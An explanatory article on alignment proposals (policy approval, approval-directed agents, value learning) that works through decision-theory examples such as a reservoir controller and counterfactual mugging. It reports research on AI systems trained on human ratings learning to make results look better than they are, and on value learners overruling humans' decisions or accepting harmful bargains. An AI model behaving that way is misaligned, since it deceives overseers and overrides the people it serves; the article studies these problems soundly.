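# Policy approval, HCH and iterated amplification: grounding an AI's values in human beliefs and judgement

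## Beliefs, values and the problem of helping someone who knows less

Policy approval, HCH and iterated amplification are proposals for basing the aims of an artificial intelligence that works for people on human judgement. Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out policy approval in a 2018 essay now titled *Policy Alignment*. Under this proposal, the machine acts in the way that the person it serves would expect to turn out best. HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH", comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of the same person, who have the same kind of help. Iterated amplification is a method for training a model toward answers of that kind. Such proposals are needed because a helper and the person being helped can want exactly the same things and still disagree about what to do.

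Suppose a machine runs the sluice gates of a reservoir above a town, and the reservoir is full after days of rain. The machine calculates that opening the gates fully now will relieve the dam and leave the town dry. The engineer in charge thinks the surge will break an old embankment downstream and flood the lower streets. The machine and the engineer put the same value on the dam, the town and its people, and disagree only about what the water will do. There is no time for a trial. Demski describes the general form of this case in *Policy Alignment*: given all the evidence so far, a plan looks good by the machine's probabilities and bad by the humans', and the decision cannot wait. This raises the question of whose beliefs should guide the decision.

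"Whoever is right" is not a useful answer, because neither the machine nor the engineer can look that up. The machine may have far more data than the engineer and still be wrong, or less well informed about the particular point at issue. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a language model first learns from text that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", and that even the latest models still produce confident falsehoods.

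### Probability, utility and the best action

Decision theory keeps beliefs and wishes apart by giving each its own numbers. A probability, in the sense used here, is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how strongly someone prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

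EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. When the agent is a machine, its "beliefs" are the probabilities it uses in its calculations, and calling them beliefs doesn't imply that it has an inner life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5 to her, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. A friend with the same utilities who gives rain a probability of 0.4 should leave it, because that yields 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. A change in utilities can also reverse the advice. If the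 walker instead values getting wet at 2, staying dry with the umbrella at 4 and staying dry without it at 8, leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it yields 4. She should now leave it, even though her probability of rain and her ranking of the three outcomes are the same as before. Neither a person's beliefs nor their wants are enough alone to determine what they should do.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account, and updating is revising those probabilities in light of the evidence. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the standard rule as p(s|o) ∝ p(s)p(o|s). The new probability of a state s after an observation o is proportional to its old probability times the probability of seeing o if s were true. Suppose a clear sky at dawn precedes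 30 per cent of wet days and 90 per cent of dry ones, and the walker, whose prior for rain is 0.6, sees a clear sky. Rain gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and dry weather gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so her new probability of rain is one third, and she should now leave the umbrella. A neighbour who started at 0.9 and saw the same sky ends at 0.75, and should still take one. The two agree about the evidence, what it indicates and how unpleasant it is to be wet, and differ only in their priors.

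This arithmetic doesn't show which prior is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that normative decision theory offers a minimal account of rationality and sets aside the question of which beliefs are reasonable. By that standard, it can be rational both for the engineer to keep the gates shut and for the machine to open them.

### Three ways of taking a target from people

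Nobody can give a machine a complete list of human utilities, so designers have to derive its target from something people do. They can have the machine copy people's actions, reward it for doing what people approve of, or have it try to work out what people want. The choice matters little when the machine and the person know the same things, but it matters a great deal when the machine knows more, as in the reservoir example.

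**Imitation.** The designer trains a model on records of what people did, and the model then takes the action it predicts a person would take. Language models begin this way, by learning to continue human text. A gate controller trained on the engineer's past decisions keeps the gates shut whenever she would have kept them shut. If it has learned hydrology she doesn't know, that knowledge affects its choices only by improving its predictions of her.

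A model trained to imitate people usually does no better than they do, but there are exceptions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on records of online chess games, using only games by players below a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. If a model reproduces the whole mixture of human moves, blunders included, it scores the average of what the players score, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting this average never beats the best player. If it almost always plays the single most probable move, it is in effect taking a majority vote, so one player's blunder is outvoted by the many players who avoided it. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, and further experiments suggest the reason is a lack of diversity in the data.

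Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with invented facts and simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts, a model trained on their writing still answered more than 80 per cent of queries correctly. Those experts made their mistakes independently, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Voting can't correct a misconception that all the voters share. If every engineer in the records kept the gates shut because they overrated the danger to embankments, the imitator will also keep them shut.

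In the approval approach, people judge what the machine does, and training pushes it toward whatever they judge well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant way to build general AI assistants, which is to train a model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a variant of it. In that last stage, people typically compare outputs, and the designers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer.

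The weakness of training an AI on human ratings is that people rate what they think happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave good marks when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model the problem mathematically, with an AI that observes the whole situation and a rater who observes only part of it. They prove conditions under which training on such ratings must produce an AI that makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices performance to make a good impression, or both. The more the AI knows that the rater does not, the more opportunity it has to do this.

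Christiano's *Approval directed agents* proposes a more careful version. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates the action itself, before it has any effects, and his rating is usually hypothetical. Christiano concedes that the quality of the decisions cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good. In the reservoir example, the gates stay shut unless long consideration would change the engineer's mind.

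Even when the overseer is well informed, approval works as a target only if the ratings reflect how bad a mistake would be, as well as which action is best. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he assumes that Hugh, his overseer, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has a 99 per cent chance of scoring 1, so Arthur crosses, however many people a collapse would kill. If Hugh instead gives −1000 to a fatal crossing, −1 to a needless detour and 0 to anything else, crossing averages −10 and the detour about −1, so Arthur takes the detour.

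Christiano writes in *Abstract approval-direction* that the overseer, here Hugh, needs to know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more". In his example, a diamond is in one of two boxes. The overseer can steer the machine toward the better choice by working out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the machine's evidence and its time to think, without finding out where the diamond actually is. This requires far less than omniscience, but it is still a lot to ask of an engineer overseeing a model that has processed every gauge reading in the valley.

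The third approach, **value learning**, infers a utility function from human behaviour, which the machine then pursues using its own beliefs. The standard example is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. In the Bayesian form that Evans and colleagues use, the designer starts with a prior over possible utility functions, adds a model of how a person with given utilities would choose, and updates on the person's choices. The model allows for mistakes by making actions with higher expected utility more probable, and a noise parameter sets how reliably the person takes the best one.

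False beliefs are harder to handle than slips because they distort behaviour systematically, and an algorithm that ignores them infers the wrong wishes. Evans and colleagues describe a person who walks a long way round and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have wanted the café and avoided the shorter route because a doughnut shop there would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Her path is the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to estimate her beliefs and preferences together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports a related experiment with users who misunderstood how their actions would affect the world. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that users understand these effects, learned incorrect rewards, but it could recover accurate ones once it used an estimate of what the users believed.

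A deeper difficulty, which Demski credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is that if we can assume any kind of irrationality, we can attribute any values to a person and still explain everything they do. Value learning therefore depends on assumptions about how people err, and these assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

When value learning succeeds, it makes full use of what the AI knows and the human doesn't. Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Policy Alignment*, gives the example of an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers. Its owner is unaware of this and would rather it didn't waste money on a ticket. A value learner would buy the ticket and make the owner rich, while an AI that imitates the owner or goes by the owner's present approval would not. Demski replies that the example depends on saying the AI "knows" the numbers. An owner who has reason to think the AI is badly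 calibrated about lotteries has no reason to want it to buy tickets, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether an AI has the right numbers or is deluded.

Assistance games are the modern form of value learning. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the human knows at the start what the reward depends on, so the machine has to learn it by watching and interacting. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant cut a simulated human builder's place-and-break actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the target house from about 71 to 80 per cent. The machine in these games has a reason to accept correction because it is uncertain about the human's goal, but that reason does not necessarily extend to disagreements about facts. *Corrigible Assistance in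 One Round* (2026) follows the usual convention that both players know the starting probabilities, so that either can calculate what the machine believes at each step. This convention hardly covers cases like the reservoir, where the machine may have no doubt about what the engineer wants but opens the gates because it treats her beliefs about the embankment as an error.

### Right on the training data, wrong elsewhere

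Whether that is good news depends on how far people can trust the machine's beliefs in this kind of situation. A model learns from a set of labelled cases, D, and people then want its predictions on a different set, D*. When D* differs in kind from D, researchers call this distribution shift, and good performance on D may be only weak evidence that the model will do well on D*.

This happens because many rules fit the same data. Suppose the reservoir model learned from thirty years of floods in which the water never rose above the embankment's stone footing. "The embankment holds" and "the embankment holds while the water stays below the footing" make identical predictions for every one of those floods. Training compares predictions with the record, so it cannot distinguish the two rules, and another thirty years of ordinary floods would not help. This week's flood would, because it is the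 first in which the water rises above the footing.

The same gap affects targets as well as facts. Christiano observes in *Approval directed agents* that agents that maximise a person's reported approval in test cases may not do so in general, just as humans do not reliably maximise reproductive fitness.

Models do sometimes get new kinds of cases right. Abreu and colleagues consider questions whose answers require joining two facts that no single expert knows, so nothing in the training data answers them directly. Their explanation of how a model could succeed requires that the learner favour simple solutions and that joining facts be simpler than memorising every combination. A model's behaviour on D* thus depends on assumptions that do not come from D. These assumptions act as a prior, though in a neural network nobody writes them down. They come from the network's design and the way it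 is trained.

Theorists do have an explicit prior of this sort. The Solomonoff prior covers every computer program that could generate an agent's observations and gives shorter programs more weight, so worlds with shorter programs start out more probable. It contains, in Demski's phrase, "no information about our world in particular". Researchers disagree about whether a machine could safely act on a prior that favours simplicity.

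A designer who wants human judgement to guide the machine therefore has to settle two questions. The first is how to build a target from human deliberation that improves on one tired engineer's quick verdict, perhaps by giving her time, assistants and other machines to consult. The target must still reflect what she cares about. The second is whether that target can include beliefs about the world, including the prior they start from, as well as wishes. If it can include only wishes, the machine has to get the facts from its own training.

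## Policy approval: judging the machine's policy by the human's expectations

Policy approval draws on a person's beliefs as well as their wishes. *Policy Alignment* grew out of a conversation in which Demski told the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong that a machine could learn a person's utility function, try to maximise it, and still not be perfectly aligned with that person. Armstrong challenged him to write down examples. The alternative Demski sketches in the essay came from a separate conversation with Andrew Critch. Demski first called it policy approval, but he worried that the name sounded too much like Christiano's approval-directed agents, which work differently. He changed it to "policy alignment" when Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory, suggested the term.

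### The rule

Demski imagines a robot helping a perfectly rational human, who has a probability function P_H and a utility function U_H. The robot is in an epistemic state e, meaning everything it has observed and worked out so far, and it has to pick an action. The expression R(e) = a stands for the proposition that the robot does a when it is in state e. The human would like the robot to choose as follows:

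R(e) = the action a that maximises Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

The sum runs over every complete state of the world, s. It gives the expected utility, by the human's own probabilities, of the robot's doing a in state e. Demski allows a causal version of the formula for humans who prefer to reason about what an action would bring about. The value learner's rule differs only in whose probabilities it uses:

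R(e) = the action a that maximises Σ P_R(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

Here P_R is the robot's own probability function. Demski assumes the value learner knows U_H perfectly, so that any failure must come from the probabilities.

The human does not need to see what the machine sees, because she is judging a policy, a plan for what to do in each state the machine might be in. Suppose the engineer at the reservoir gives the embankment a 0.3 chance of being sound. Only the machine can read a buried sensor, but she believes it reports "sound" for 95 per cent of sound embankments and 5 per cent of weak ones. Opening the gates is worth +100 if the embankment is sound and −100 if it is weak, and keeping them shut is worth 0. By her probabilities, the policy of opening the gates only when the sensor reports "sound" is worth 0.3 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 25, so the machine follows it, even though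 she would keep the gates shut on her own evidence. If she thought the sensor was no better than chance, the same policy would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = −20, and the machine would keep the gates shut whatever the sensor reported.

A machine that follows the human's prior will usually behave as if it has learned from its evidence. With its greater computing power, it can search more plans than the human could, scoring each by her probabilities and utilities. This doesn't show that her beliefs are good enough to be used this way.

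The robot still needs beliefs of its own, because it can't read P_H and U_H directly and has to estimate them. Demski thinks this is less dangerous than letting the robot act on its own view of the plan. If it knows that people would strongly object, it doesn't go ahead. The proposal therefore depends on the robot being right about the engineer's beliefs and values, while value learning also requires it to be right about the embankment.

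A harder problem is that e may be an enormous stream of data, parts of which no human could understand. The human then has no real expectation about what would follow from a given response to it. Demski suggests that the machine choose among compact descriptions of its policy instead. He concedes that humans might still be unable to understand a policy written as a computer program, and that it is unclear what a correct human-readable description would be.

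### Separating wishes from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises Armstrong's point about irrationality, which affects any value learner. The paper describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all her rationality and biases. It assumes that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

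Even then, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because we can posit a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. An engineer who keeps the gates shut when the embankment looks weak may want a dry town and choose well. She may also want a flooded town and always choose the worst action by her own standards, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. A wrong guess about the reward function could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine adopts, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake.

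This is a "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no method of inference succeeds without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that preferring simple explanations, the usual way round such theorems, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Absurd accounts can be very short by this measure. One gives the engineer a reward for doing exactly what she does and a planner that picks the largest immediate reward, which takes hardly more code than describing her behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no code, so a sensible account of her wishes is about as simple as one that gives her exactly the opposite wishes.

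A sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to state how strong each human bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and ask why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture with qualitative support. Their results about simplicity also require a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define precisely. They conclude that the designer has to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. According to Demski, Armstrong is optimistic that such background knowledge will be enough to recover human values.

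The theorem also applies to policy approval, although Demski uses it as a reason to look for an approach that doesn't need the utility function. If any reward function fits a person's behaviour given the right planner, so does any combination of beliefs and wishes. Demski acknowledges part of this when he writes that human probabilities are probably incoherent, so the machine still has to work out which of them are irrational. Policy approval does avoid a different problem, which would remain even if people never made mistakes.

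### Trading probability against utility

Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009) shows that probability and utility can be mixed without changing any preference. Demski calls this Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, because Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker had made a similar observation earlier. The method starts by multiplying each world's probability by its utility to get Q. The expected utility of any set of worlds is its total Q divided by its total probability. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe the academic counterpart, in which a ratio of two measures of this kind represents any preferences between events that satisfy Bolker's axioms.

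In an example with three worlds, each has a probability of 1/3, and their utilities are 1, 0 and −1. We add half of each world's Q to its probability, keep Q the same, and divide Q by the new probability to get the new utility.

| World | Probability | Utility | Q | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/6 | −2 |

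The second description looks like a different person, who is more hopeful about the good world and more afraid of the bad one. In this framework, though, choosing an action means choosing a set of worlds, namely those in which the agent takes it. The two descriptions rank every possible set in the same order:

| Set of worlds | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2/3 |
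| Good or middling | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Middling | 0 | 0 |
| Good or bad | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Middling or bad | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Bad | −1 | −2 |

The order stays the same because each old expected utility x becomes x / (1 + x/2), which increases with x as long as x stays above −2. That is also the condition for all the new probabilities to be positive. The word "rotation" comes from a diagram in Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*, which plots each event as an arrow, with probability on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. An arrow's direction shows how good the event is, and turning or slanting the whole diagram doesn't change the order of the directions.

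This matters to a value learner because it keeps the human's utilities and discards her probabilities. Suppose the machine believes that a plan has a 0.6 chance of producing the good world and a 0.4 chance of producing the bad one, while doing nothing produces the middling world, which is worth 0. With the first set of utilities, the plan is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the machine goes ahead. With the second set, it is worth 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, so the machine does nothing. The human's preferences are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which answer is right. Policy approval uses her probabilities and utilities together and gets the same ranking from either description.

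Shah, in his comments on *Policy Alignment*, suggests that probabilities and utilities can still be told apart, because probabilities change with new information and ideal utilities don't. That doesn't distinguish the two descriptions in this example. If the person learns that the bad world is impossible, the other two worlds have probabilities of 1/2 each under the first description, and 3/5 and 2/5 under the second. The utilities don't change in either description, and the two still agree about every choice.

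There are better reasons for caution. Demski notes that if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, the freedom to rotate disappears, because any rotation would make some probabilities negative. He also admits that the framework requires preferences between any two events, including events nobody could bring about, which "might be a little absurd". Some readers of *Probability is real and value is complex* regard the rotation as a neat mathematical trick, and one prefers to define probability by what makes beliefs coherent before bringing in preferences.

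Economists have met the same problem. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* examines Leonard Savage's classic model, which derives a person's probabilities from their choices. It finds that infinitely many priors fit the same choices unless one assumes that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state of the world, and no behaviour could confirm that assumption. A designer who also asks people what they believe still needs a reason to treat their answers as the true probabilities, and their choices don't supply one.

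### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Demski's examples against value learning rely on an idea from decision theory, which Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduces with a story. Omega, an imaginary, completely honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

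Once you know that the coin came up tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in expectation, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateful agent judges its options by everything it now knows, and it refuses. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior and keeps to it after the evidence arrives, so it pays. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. One attraction of UDT is that the agent never regrets in advance what its later self will do.

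Whether paying is the better policy depends on what else is in the prior. A reader of Nesov's essay imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a published conversation with staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Demski calls "which prior?" a basic problem for UDT and says reasonable people disagree about updatelessness.

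Policy approval settles conflicts between the human and the machine by deferring to the human's prior, just as UDT settles conflicts between an agent's earlier and later selves by deferring to the earlier self's prior. In Demski's three cases, a value learner knows the human's utilities exactly but would still depart from what she wants. He makes the value learner updateless too, so that ordinary updating can't explain its failures.

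### Three cases against value learning

**Digits of pi.** In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi, and Omega asks for money if the 10,000th digit is even. Someone who can't work out the digit may still treat its parity as a fair coin flip. Demski's machine has the first million digits in its prior, while the human knows no more than a hundred. If Omega asks for the money, the human would want the machine to pay, because by her probabilities that policy has an expected value of $4,950. The machine refuses because its prior already tells it that the digit is even. It may also try to stop the human from paying.

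Shah responds that the machine ought to stop her, because it knows she will lose money. Demski replies that the argument "won't land" with anyone who thinks people should refuse to pay in any counterfactual mugging. Those who would pay have a stronger reason to side with Demski. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that can't compute the digit but is writing a program that can. Deciding now whether the program should pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that takes such bets will write a program that pays, even when the program can compute the answer as easily as 2 + 2. A human designing a machine that knows more mathematics than she does is in much the same position.

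The story may not be fully coherent, though. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that Omega must know what the agent would have done if it had checked the digit and found it even. If the digit is odd, a correct check could not have given that result, so it is unclear what Omega is predicting. The case is therefore persuasive only to people who agree that the agent should pay and think the prediction makes sense.

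In Demski's next case, the machine's prior is too broad. It uses the Solomonoff prior, which may give some strange world more weight than ours. The inhabitants of that world could offer a bargain in which the machine serves alien values on Earth and in most other universes, and they maximise human utility in their own. Suppose the prior gives their world a hundred times the weight of ours, and the deal gives up one unit of value here for a tenth of a unit there. Weighted by that prior, the deal gains 100 × 0.1 = 10 and loses 1, so an updateless machine accepts. A machine using policy approval refuses unless humans would approve of the deal themselves.

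Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is especially probable, but he finds it plausible that some odd universes outweigh ours in the Solomonoff prior and that offers of this kind could come from them. The danger comes from combining a broad prior with updatelessness. A machine that updated on being on Earth would assign the alien world almost no probability and reject the deal, but it would also refuse to pay Omega. Together, the two cases bear on how much information an updateless machine's prior should contain, since too much makes the machine turn down deals that the human would want and too little makes it accept deals that she would hate.

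In Demski's last case, which has the form of the reservoir example and doesn't involve Omega, the human and the machine simply have different priors. A plan is worth +100 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth 0. The human puts the chance of success at 0.1, so she calculates the plan's expected value as 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. The machine puts the chance at 0.9 and calculates 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = +85. They have no time to test who is right. The value learner carries out the plan, but the policy-approval machine doesn't.

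Demski says that the policy-approval machine does the right thing here, but that doesn't follow from the numbers alone. The plan is worth trying if its chance of success is above one third. If the machine's estimate of 0.9 is sound, deferring to the human loses 85 units of expected value, and if her estimate of 0.1 is sound, the value learner loses 35. The human is also judging what the machine should do when it is 90 per cent confident. If she believed that plans it is this confident in succeed more than a third of the time, she would approve of carrying them out. The case therefore requires her to treat the machine's confidence as almost no evidence, either because she has seen it fail or because she is wrong about it.

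Demski himself raises another objection, which is that people want a say in large decisions about their future, and a value learner that knew this would try to prevent such a standoff. It might also count overruling people as a harm. In this example, a harm of more than 85 would be enough to stop it. This protection depends on how accurately the machine estimates how much people mind, and a machine that is confident enough in a valuable enough plan will still overrule them. A policy-approval machine can believe that its plan is good and also recognise that the human would rather it gave way. Demski considers this a possible advantage but not a guaranteed one, since the human's own beliefs might favour a machine that resists.

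One commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggests building a machine that uses human utilities and its own beliefs, but asks for clarification whenever its choice departs too far from what policy approval recommends. That seems sensible when there is time to ask, but in the last case there isn't. The same commenter expects counterexamples to policy approval to be easy to find too. Demski agrees, but thinks they will be harder to find than counterexamples to value learning.

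### Whether a better decision theory would be enough

Shah's main objection applies to all three cases. He thinks they show a machine that has the right utility function but maximises it badly. Decision theory is the study of how to maximise a utility function properly, so the remedy would be a better decision theory, without bringing in human beliefs. He would summarise Demski's claim as "Even assuming we know the true utility function, optimizing it is hard."

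Demski accepts the summary but says it omits the source of the difficulty. An agent can't foresee the results of its actions, so it has to maximise expected utility as a substitute for utility, and expected utility is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. Shah answers that he would consider the job done if someone could magically give the machine the true utility function and a prior that matched the actual universe. Demski would not call that machine aligned unless it could also explain, in a way humans could follow, why its prior was right. Otherwise, people might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Shah judges success by whether things turn out well by human values, while Demski judges it by whether people have good reason to trust the machine. Shah agrees that his own standard isn't achievable in practice, and says he generally favours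 approaches like Demski's for practical reasons.

To reach people who would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, Demski offers another example. Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the machine can press a button to take all of the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the machine will take half, and $10 otherwise. It makes the prediction with a fairly simple procedure, and the machine's prior already includes a short proof of what Omega does. A value learner therefore knows how much is in the box. Taking all of a known sum beats taking half of it, so the machine takes everything and gets $10. The human doesn't have the proof. By her probabilities, a machine that takes half will probably find $1,000 in the box and leave with $500, so a policy-approval machine takes half. (Demski's comment actually has this machine taking "all the money". Shah asked whether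 he meant half, and only half fits the argument.)

A reply in the same discussion disputes the set-up. Omega's prediction depends on what the machine will do, so a proof of the prediction also settles the machine's action, leaving it nothing to decide. If the proof isn't in the prior, a value learner with a good decision theory can take half and get the $500. Demski answers that the machine might not realise that the proof settles its own action, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. It could then know the prediction but remain uncertain about its own action. Its probabilities would no longer link the two, so it would see no reason to take only half. He agrees that having the proof in the prior causes the trouble, but he doubts that designers can simply remove it, because the prior must still contain enough for the machine to understand how the problem works.

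The example supports Demski's claim that a correct utility function is not enough, since the same machine gets $10 or $500 depending on what its prior contains. It gives less support to the claim that the prior should be the human's. The human's prior works here because she happens not to have read the proof. If she had read it and also failed to see that it concerned the machine's own choice, policy approval would get $10 as well. Demski suggests more broadly that human priors contain enough to make sense of the world, but not so much that every bargain is already decided.

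In the discussion of *Policy Alignment*, Demski writes that he accepts the proposal only as far as he accepts UDT, "which is not entirely". His later essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains part of the reason. Suppose Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of that toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. An updateless agent keeps paying forever because of what it would have received on heads. Demski thinks that an agent may eventually have to accept the facts, and that UDT gives no good account of how it would.

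The same essay describes designers who know the correct human utility function and only need to choose a prior for an updateless machine. The natural choice is "exactly our own prior", but nobody knows precisely what that is. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of them would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. They would want the machine to find out which is correct and drop the other. The machine would have to update on that question, even if it was updateless about everything else.

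## Which human beliefs: actual, trusted or endorsed

The main objection to policy approval is that people misjudge risks, contradict themselves and believe in ghosts, so a machine that plans by their probabilities seems bound to repeat their mistakes. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski calls this "somewhat true and somewhat not", and how true it is depends on which beliefs the machine uses. It could use the beliefs that a person's behaviour reveals, those beliefs together with whatever she would accept from sources she trusts (which could include the machine itself), or the beliefs she would endorse on reflection. The engineer at the reservoir may act as if the embankment were weak, trust a flood model that rates it as sound, and decide after some thought that her fear comes from one accident she saw as a student.

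### Beliefs revealed by behaviour

Demski doesn't want a machine to act on a prior extracted from human behaviour or the brain, because such beliefs are often irrational and inadequate for the task. They are still useful for working out what people want, since a person's ratings make sense only given what she thinks is happening.

Lang and Forré turn this into a mathematical method. They assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features of the AI's behaviour, and that her rating of an observation o is

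rating(o) = Σ (how strongly she believes feature f is present in o) × (how much she values f)

Suppose she cares about only two features of a robot hand's performance, whether it grasps a ball and whether it strains a joint. She watches one video, believes the hand grasped the ball without straining a joint, and gives it 10. She watches another, believes the hand grasped the ball but strained a joint, and gives it 4. She therefore values a grasp at 10 and a strain at −6. If the hand in the first video actually missed the ball and strained a joint, the designer can score that performance at −6, although she gave it 10.

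With only the first video, the designer couldn't have worked out what she thinks of strain. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs complete when it leaves no such ambiguity. They prove that a model is complete if her beliefs about the observations can be combined, by adding and scaling, to match every combination of features that can occur.

The corrected values then become the machine's target, and the evaluator's beliefs play no further part. Lang and Forré's method is therefore a form of value learning, whereas policy approval would act on the beliefs. The method also needs a description of the evaluator's features, which Lang and Forré admit nobody has. They suggest that the internal representations of a large pre-trained model could replace this description if a linear translation from those representations to the evaluator's features exists. Their paper is theoretical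 and leaves testing this idea to future work.

### Beliefs plus trusted sources

Demski's first defence of policy approval relies on trusted beliefs. If a person trusts certain machine-learning algorithms more than she trusts herself, the machine can run those algorithms and use their output. Her prior doesn't have to contain the answers, as long as it contains sensible views about who or what is likely to have them.

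The plan from Demski's third case, worth +100 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails, shows how much this can change. Suppose the human's probability of success is 0.1 before she takes the machine's forecast into account, and the machine forecasts success. She believes its forecasts are 95 per cent accurate, meaning that it forecasts success for 95 per cent of the plans that would succeed and 5 per cent of those that would fail. By the updating rule, her new probability is

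(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

The plan is then worth 0.68 × 100 − 0.32 × 50, or about +52, and a policy-approval machine carries it out. If she believes the forecasts are only 60 per cent accurate, her new probability is 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. The plan is then worth about −29, and the machine does not carry it out. The machine carries out the plan only if she believes the forecasts are more than about 82 per cent accurate.

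Demski's reply to Shah's lottery example, in which the owner doesn't know that the machine knows the winning numbers, also depends on trust. If she thinks the machine is well calibrated about lotteries, so that events it considers 90 per cent likely happen about nine times in ten, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets whenever it is sure of the numbers. The policy-approval machine then buys the ticket, even though she doesn't know that it is sure this time.

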